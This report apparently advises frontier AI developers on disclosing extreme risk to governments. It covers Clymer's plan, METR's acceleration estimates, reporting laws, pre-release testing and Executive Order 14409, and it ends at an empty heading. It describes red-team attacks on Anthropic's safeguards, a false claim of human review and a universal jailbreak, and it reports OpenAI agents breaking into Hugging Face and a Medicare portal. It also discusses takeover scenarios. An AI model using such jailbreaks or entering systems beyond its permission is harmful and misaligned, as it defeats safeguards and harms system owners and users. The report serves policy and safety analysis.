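# How a frontier AI developer should inform and work with governments about extreme AI risk

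## What Clymer's plan asks of a developer and where governments come in

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. People at these companies have warned for years that later models could cause a catastrophe, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union now have offices that examine frontier models. Developers therefore have to decide what to tell officials about the danger, when to tell them, and how much government involvement to ask for.

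Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) covers these decisions as part of a wider playbook for a hypothetical responsible developer, which he calls Magma. Clymer works at Redwood Research on methods for judging whether an AI system is safe, according to *Joshua Clymer*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He asks readers to treat the post as "an informal summary of a worldview" and not as a polished recommendation to companies, and he labels several of its numbers as guesses.

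### Magma and its assumptions

Magma's one aim is to reduce extreme AI risk, which Clymer defines as the risk of catastrophes in which AI systems, or people who control them, disempower sovereign democratic governments. This definition excludes job losses and ordinary cybercrime.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* assumes that Magma was within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, and that developers will be able to automate AI research within three years. Better software alone might then produce vastly superhuman AI within a year. Magma also doesn't know how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. That uncertainty is a reason not to shut everything down at once, because that gamble makes the most sense if safety is very hard.

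The plan runs until Magma reaches one of three endpoints. In the first, AI systems take over its research so completely that the human staff no longer matter. In the second, frontier developers agree to pause for more than about four months, which is the outcome Clymer prefers if they can achieve it. In the third, Magma slows down alone and lets others overtake it, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

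### The change at threefold acceleration

Clymer's advice depends on AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI systems speed up AI software research. Until that factor reaches about three, he recommends that Magma build more capable models at close to full speed, slowing by no more than about 5% for safety, and spend most of its safety resources preparing for later dangers. Clymer argues that models at this stage are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that political will is probably too low for one company's restraint to slow the others. Moving fast would also give Magma things it will want later, including more convincing demonstrations of risk and more influence with governments.

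Past threefold, each gain in capability adds more danger, competition becomes more harmful, and slowing down at some point is likely to be right. Clymer is much less sure what to do in this period. He would take a coordinated pause whenever one is plausible. If none is, a developer among the leaders should stay in the race and aim for safe automation, and one that is falling decisively behind should leave the race and put its resources into safety and advocacy. He holds the last two rules weakly, and he calls the threefold threshold fairly arbitrary.

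By late 2026 at least one company may have crossed Clymer's threshold of a threefold speedup. That threshold refers to software research alone, and Clymer guesses that reaching it would multiply the overall pace of AI progress by only about 1.5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This estimate is closer to a measure of the overall pace, so the relevant comparison is with Clymer's 1.5. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI assistance alone would then have multiplied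 the pace by about 1.8, which is still above 1.5.

On Clymer's rough conversion, Anthropic had probably passed the threshold by autumn 2026. This is uncertain because the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers.

 

A developer in that position is already past the half of the plan that Clymer is confident in, and still has to carry out the part Clymer trusts least.

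### Where governments come in

The post's advice on contact with governments is scattered, and most of it concerns the early period. Such contact is not a separate goal for Magma.

Raising awareness of risk comes first among Magma's preparations. Magma would publish investigations of misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and tell the public the most important facts plainly. Clymer's stated purpose is to make other developers more willing to guard against the danger, so officials are only part of the audience. Advocating helpful regulation serves the same purpose, though he doesn't say which regulation.

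Clymer is most definite about security. Magma will eventually have to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, against the most capable states. He reports that experts say this requires working closely with government agencies, which have spent years breaking into companies and have attack methods that nobody else has. The agencies should therefore help attack Magma's defences while Magma is still building them, and he warns that this cannot wait until the last minute. "Advocating for government assistance with security" is among the highest-scoring early actions in his ranking. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation report for the similar point that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

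Clymer also suggests that Magma win contracts for military AI and build software that advises members of government, on the grounds that a careful developer should handle such high-stakes uses. This fits poorly with the rest of the plan, because a company that sells to officials has a commercial reason to keep them happy. Finally, Clymer says a developer that is falling behind late in the race should press as hard as it can for governments to intervene.

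In practice "government" means several bodies with different jobs:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models and is the main point of contact for American developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing and research for the British government.
- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it comes closest to the agencies Clymer has in mind for security.
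- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend American civilian agencies and critical infrastructure.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Informing one government agency does not inform the rest. In spring 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview while CISA reportedly had no access to it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

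### What developers know and what governments can do

A developer is the first to learn what a new model can do. It also sees incidents in testing and internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often before any release. Internal deployment matters more as AI does more of the research. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Outsiders cannot observe internal deployment unless the company lets them.

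Anthropic has reported less to the public than it has privately. In August 2026, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR saw both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its wider assessment, to avoid helping rival developers. That concern is a legitimate reason to withhold material from the public, but a much weaker reason to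 withhold it from a government agency that can keep secrets.

The gap can also exist inside a company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, a government that heard only from executives would have missed the warnings too.

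Governments can bind a developer's competitors, which the developer cannot do itself. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this point in a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The statement describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

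Some legislators instead wanted the companies to act first. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves at once, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The letter did not offer this as a substitute for law. However, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

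### Why officials might not believe a warning

A company that asks the government to slow AI down is also asking it to slow the company's rivals. Clymer thinks this is most a problem for a developer that has fallen behind, because officials may take its pleas as "an attempt to slow the leader so they can catch up". His remedy is a costly signal, an action that makes a warning more believable because it hurts the developer giving it. A developer that stops advancing its own models gives up the chance to catch up, which is what it would gain from a cynical warning.

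It is uncertain whether this would work, and readers of the post doubted it. One commenter gave perhaps a 15% chance that the important players would listen if the leading company shut down with a dramatic warning, and expected them to ignore a company that was behind. Another thought a developer leaving the race should spend its remaining money on safety and lobbying instead of simply closing.

A developer that is in the lead also faces this suspicion. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that he was sincere but objected that his proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was ahead at the time. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. The objection is reasonable because the one step Anthropic took alone, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, did little to reduce its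 lead.

OpenAI has made somewhat more visible sacrifices. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman later said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Neither example is clear-cut, because the pause followed a public embarrassment, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

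Anthropic made its largest visible sacrifice in a different dispute. It refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and named the company a supply-chain risk. This is evidence that the company will bear losses for a principle, but weaker evidence that it believes its own forecasts of catastrophe. The dispute also damaged relations with the officials who would need to hear those forecasts.

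### What companies have said in public

Clymer complained in January 2025 that no AI company was plainly stating what he considered the most important fact, that developers might within four years build AI that could easily overpower humanity. Company leaders had already talked about extinction, and several had signed a public statement on it, but Clymer wanted a forecast with its implications spelled out.

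The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what companies and their leaders were saying as of November 2025:

| Company | Company communications on extreme risk | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular | Amodei repeatedly explicit |
| OpenAI | Occasional | Altman milder than in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Rare | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg regular; Google's leadership silent |
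| Meta | Rare | Mark Zuckerberg less urgent; Yann LeCun dismissive |
| xAI | None | Elon Musk outspoken for years |
| DeepSeek | Little, but increasing | Chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Z.ai | None | Chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rare | Rare |

At most of these companies, then, individuals gave the warnings rather than the company itself. Ten months after Clymer wrote, his complaint still applied to nearly all of the companies.

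Warnings from inside the labs became much blunter in 2026. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In a September essay, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned the same month, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. According to The State of AI, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

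In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus of more than 250 pages. These counts prove little, since companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and objected that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and plays down the danger.

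*What AI companies should do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a stricter standard by asking developers to clearly describe a worst plausible outcome and state how likely they think it is. People at Anthropic come closest to meeting it. Hubinger's estimate is one example, and Nolan reports another from Amodei, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But these are personal estimates, and an official cannot tell from them what the company believes or what it would want a government to do about the risk.

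## What to tell officials, whom to tell and when

An official can act on a warning only if it names a danger, gives some idea of how likely it is and asks for something. The document that should do this is a threat assessment: a developer's account of what a model can do, what harm could follow, how likely that harm is and how sure the developer is. A useful one covers eight points:

- Capability evidence: what the model did, in which test, with how much human help, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the result.
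- Harm pathway: the steps from the capability to the harm, including who would have to act and what could stop them.
- Likelihood: a number or a range, over a stated period.
- Confidence: how good the evidence is and what would change the developer's mind.
- Safeguards: what protections exist, how the developer tested them and which ways around them it knows of.
- Internal deployment: which models staff already use, including unreleased ones, and what those models may do without approval.
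- Expected next capabilities: what the next model will probably be able to do, and when.
- The decision: what the developer wants the official to do, and by what date.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early scheme that covers much of this. Development details, such as the data and design of an upcoming training run, would go only to governments. Safety test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that supplied their own reports. The scheme includes near misses and evidence of abilities such as deception and long-term planning. However, developers wouldn't have to state how probable a threat is or what decision they want from officials. A threat assessment needs both, because otherwise officials have to guess how worried the developer is and whether it wants anything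 done.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes fairly close to a full threat assessment. It covers specific ways misaligned models could cause catastrophe, grades its claims with phrases like "very unlikely", lists its own limitations and describes how the company monitors internal use. It also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But it is 186 pages long. An official needs the same content in three or four pages, with the long version available to the agency's technical staff.

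The technical staff will need the long version, because a developer's evidence can be weaker than its summary. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how Anthropic staff used the models, which provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

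### Choosing the recipient

Kolt and colleagues suggest judging a government recipient on its ability to keep secrets, its technical competence, its power to act and its independence. They don't expect one body to be best at everything, and propose sending cyber information to cyber agencies and biological information to biosecurity agencies.

In 2026 it became harder to judge how independent CAISI, the main American contact, is. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This may get a warning to someone with power faster, but it also makes it easier for political staff to soften a technical finding before anyone else sees it. A developer with a serious warning should therefore give the same document to at least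 two bodies, for example CAISSI and the NSA, and tell each that the other has it.

Officials also need to hear from people below the executives. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a US agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. The proposal is based on a hypothetical emergency in which a new model speeds up a company's research tenfold and a few employees are very worried, but they don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper also recommends government auditors based inside the companies and a hotline staffed by AI security experts.

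Governments have adopted more of the first proposal than the second. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California, New York and the EU have since created their own reporting duties. In October 2026 the White House also introduced a reporting mandate, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

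The closest public example of the interviews comes from METR, a non-profit. Its team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer could offer a government agency the same access without waiting for a law. California's law at least protects some safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

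### What the law requires

The legal duties are a minimum, and they mostly concern accidents that have already happened.

| Rules | Recipient | Deadline for incidents | Other reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
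| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Published safety protocols |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | EU AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A report on each model, normally before it goes on the market |

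The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The act itself requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

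The two state laws could still change. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot repeal a statute. None of the main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

California's summaries of internal use are the most useful item in the table for extreme risk, because they concern models the public may never see. SB 53's incident duties are narrower than they look. They cover events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a government website and causes little damage would probably fall outside them.

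### How often to report

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If a developer briefs an official every three months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between briefings. With six months between briefings the factor is about 3.2, and with one month about 1.2. These factors are this report's calculations, not METR's, and they assume that the trend holds. They are only a rough guide to risk, since a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

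Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, so even someone who reads every one can be months behind. A short monthly update would remove most of that delay with little effort.

A developer should tell officials about some events without waiting for the next month. The most important is probably a new model becoming available to most of the company's employees. According to Brinsa, METR found this date especially useful in its assessment of Anthropic because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor. The release can come months later or never. METR (2026) also argued in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at release. A developer and an agency should agree in advance which other events trigger a call, such as a model crossing a danger threshold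 or acting outside its permitted systems. Otherwise the company will decide what counts as serious during an incident, when it has the most reason to wait.

### Four disclosures in 2026

| Disclosure | Who was told, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | US officials, around its restricted launch in April | Alarm in the White House and uneven access across agencies |
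| OpenAI's breach of a Medicare portal | Australia's government, in September, about three months late | Public anger and plans for tougher rules |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | US government and outside cryptographers for the published results; US government and some companies for the secret ones | A calm reception for the first, confusion over the second |
| AI research acceleration at Anthropic | METR in detail, the public in part | Outside criticism of the public wording three months later |

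Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and said at the time that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. The account relies on unnamed insiders and appeared five months later, so it is weak evidence about how the briefings went. But if the launch set off the alarm, as those insiders claim, the briefings had not prepared senior officials for it. CISA reportedly still lacked access that spring. Anthropic should have come to the briefings with a proposed list of the agencies that needed the model and what each could do with it. In June, the government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models.

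The Medicare case is the clearest failure of the four. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", which suggests that much of the damage to OpenAI's standing came from the delay. None of the rules in the table above would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since they require reports to authorities in Sacramento, New York and Brussels. A developer whose model enters a government's systems should tell that government within a day or so, even if it doesn't yet know what the model did there.

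#### The cryptography findings

In November, Anthropic had to disclose results about lattice problems, the mathematics behind two US encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm that, in theory, attacks some of these problems faster. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November and published on 30 November.

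Those two weeks gave outsiders time to judge the severity before the public heard the news. On the day of publication, a panel of cryptographers released its own evaluation, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the standards in use than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised continuing the move to the new standards. Officials could learn from the assessment how serious the problem was, how sure the experts were and what to do.

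The handling of a second set of findings went much less smoothly. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies and called the threat significant. Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume the two most common types of public-key encryption were affected.

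On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, while Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. Neither the companies nor the government had said which standards were affected, or whether the flaws weakened or broke them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire without those details.

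The companies tried to fix this with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat, did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

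Withholding the technical details was reasonable, because attackers could use them. But the companies and agencies could have put the urgency and the reassurance in the same announcement on 2 December without revealing more. A developer should agree on the wording of such an announcement with the government when it first reports a secret finding, since rumours may force an announcement earlier than either side planned. Here, rumours had started by the last weekend of November.

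#### Anthropic's evidence on acceleration

Anthropic's disclosure about its research speed bears more directly on extreme risk than the other cases do, but less of the evidence is public. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, but it was less sure in the private version of its report. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

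The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is small, but it matters because people treat 2 as a threshold and will relax if told that the company is below it. This is a good reason to put ranges in a threat assessment. "Between 1.5 and 2.5, and we may already be past 2" would have been just as short, although the exact range would depend on the evidence.

METR's own assessment in November had a different weakness, which is that readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Bot Mutiny reports that it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

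The public does not know whether any government received the private report or the redacted evidence. SB 53 entitles California to summaries of Anthropic's assessments of internal use, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests and could leave out the measures that METR found most useful. Anthropic could show the unredacted evidence to a few cleared officials without helping its rivals, and announce that it had done so.

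### The charge that warnings are self-serving

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He claimed that the company frightens officials into passing rules that hurt smaller competitors. A simpler version of the charge is that warnings are advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable.

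Both versions have some merit. The joint statement on cryptography combined a warning with an argument against slowing legitimate research by American labs, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR assessed it. But the heaviest duties in SB 53, which Anthropic supported, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Supporting such a law would be odd for a company trying to crush start-ups. It fits better with the milder suspicion that Anthropic prefers rules it already mostly follows.

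A warning can be true even when the developer has a motive for giving it, so the most useful reply to doubts is to let someone else check it. Outside checks matter more in the United States because most information about the risks comes from the companies, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The cryptographers' panel checked the lattice results well, partly because Anthropic had published the papers and anyone could examine them. METR is a less complete answer because it depends on the developers it assesses for access, although it accepts no payment from them. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

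Stating uncertainty also helps, because someone who only wants to frighten officials has little reason to explain how they might be wrong. METR listed reasons why its estimate for Anthropic might be too high as well as too low. A developer should do the same in every threat assessment. It should also state what it stands to gain commercially if the official does what it asks, since officials will work that out anyway.

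Early in 2026 Dario Amodei similarly warned against discussing AI risk in quasi-religious language and against demanding extreme action without evidence to justify it, because he thought this had already caused a political backlash. He wanted limited rules first and stronger ones if evidence of a concrete, imminent danger appeared. He may well have been right to warn in September about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, given what such agents had done over the summer. But by his own standard, officials should have received the evidence for his timescale along with the warning.

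## Letting government agencies test models before release

A threat assessment rests on the developer's own evidence, and a sceptical official will want someone else to check it. Pre-release access lets a government agency do that by testing a model before customers or the public can use it. How much the agency learns depends on terms that the two sides should settle in writing before testing starts:

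- Model version: testers should get a version close to the one the developer plans to ship, and a second look if the developer trains it further.
- Safeguards: with safeguards off, testers can measure what the model is able to do. With them on, testers can find out how hard the protections are to get past. They need both.
- Time: a single run of some tests takes days, and the developer needs time to act on what the testers find.
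- Internal models: the agreement should cover models that staff already use, including any the company doesn't plan to release.
- Publication: the agency should be free to publish its conclusions without the company's approval, leaving out details that would help attackers.
- Bad results: both sides should write down which findings would delay a release and who decides.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both agencies versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also shared prototypes of new safeguards, documents on known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, the AI filters that screen conversations for misuse.

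The agencies found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. In one attack, falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material was enough to get past the filters. Another attack was a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. It led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company had little reason to invent successful attacks on its safeguards.

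Deeper access also creates more ways for a model or its secrets to leak. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts to produce a matrix of access types and their risks (RUSI, 2026). A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by having testers work on its own servers.

### How the agreements developed

When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions, as Out-Law News reported. A bad test result therefore had no automatic consequence, and the company still decided whether to release the model.

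In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. Since that year, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the American institute (later CAISI) models to test before release. Many of the other leading labs joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Microsoft also began a partnership with UK AISI that month, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

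Anthropic's work with the two agencies began as consultations and grew into ongoing access at several stages of model development. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that OpenAI described similar collaborations in autumn 2025. These arrangements are still voluntary, and the public knows their terms mostly from company and agency announcements.

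A developer has good reason to use both agencies. Granados Hernández describes the UK institute as respected in Washington and Brussels. A developer in a dispute with its own government, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, particularly needs a second tester that officials trust.

### A hacking test of two OpenAI models

UK AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many recommended security practices.

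| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of such a run would be less than 5%. It is less clear how well the result applies to real companies, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not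 describe what ordinary users can do.

The test still gave officials evidence that was independent of OpenAI. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and a government body with its own test and security experts now supported that rating. The National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their resilience.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI then released the model within about a week, and the institute published its results on 1 December. A short test can show that a model has a capability, but it is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Four days were enough in this case because the model succeeded. If it had failed, the testers would have had little time to find out whether longer runs or better instructions would have changed the result.

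Zero Energy also stopped being useful for ranking the strongest models the first time the institute used it. Agencies need to start building the next test before a model beats the current one, which they can do only if developers tell them early what the next model will probably be able to do.

### A filter built with nuclear weapons experts

An agency can also contribute knowledge that a company isn't allowed to have. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, spent about a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic.

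Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

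These figures are less impressive than they look because the test included few harmless prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. That leaves only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no errors on those 80, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4%.

In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can mean more false alarms than real detections. If 100 out of 100,000 such conversations were real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 attempts and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic found false alarms in live use when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool that reviews several flagged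 conversations together correctly classified these as harmless.

The classifier is still a good example of how to cooperate because it gave Anthropic a working safeguard rather than only a test score. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave American testing a more formal structure. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

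1. Several agencies, including the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides what counts as a covered frontier model.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

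The order starts step 3 up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead describe it as up to 30 days before *public* release. Under the order's wording, if a developer gives the government 30 days and its partners another 30, the public waits 60 days. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still match the wording.

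A May draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days for government testing before release. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others.

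The order also says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government therefore can't use this section as the legal basis for licensing, but agencies can still use the powers they already have under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

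### The June restrictions

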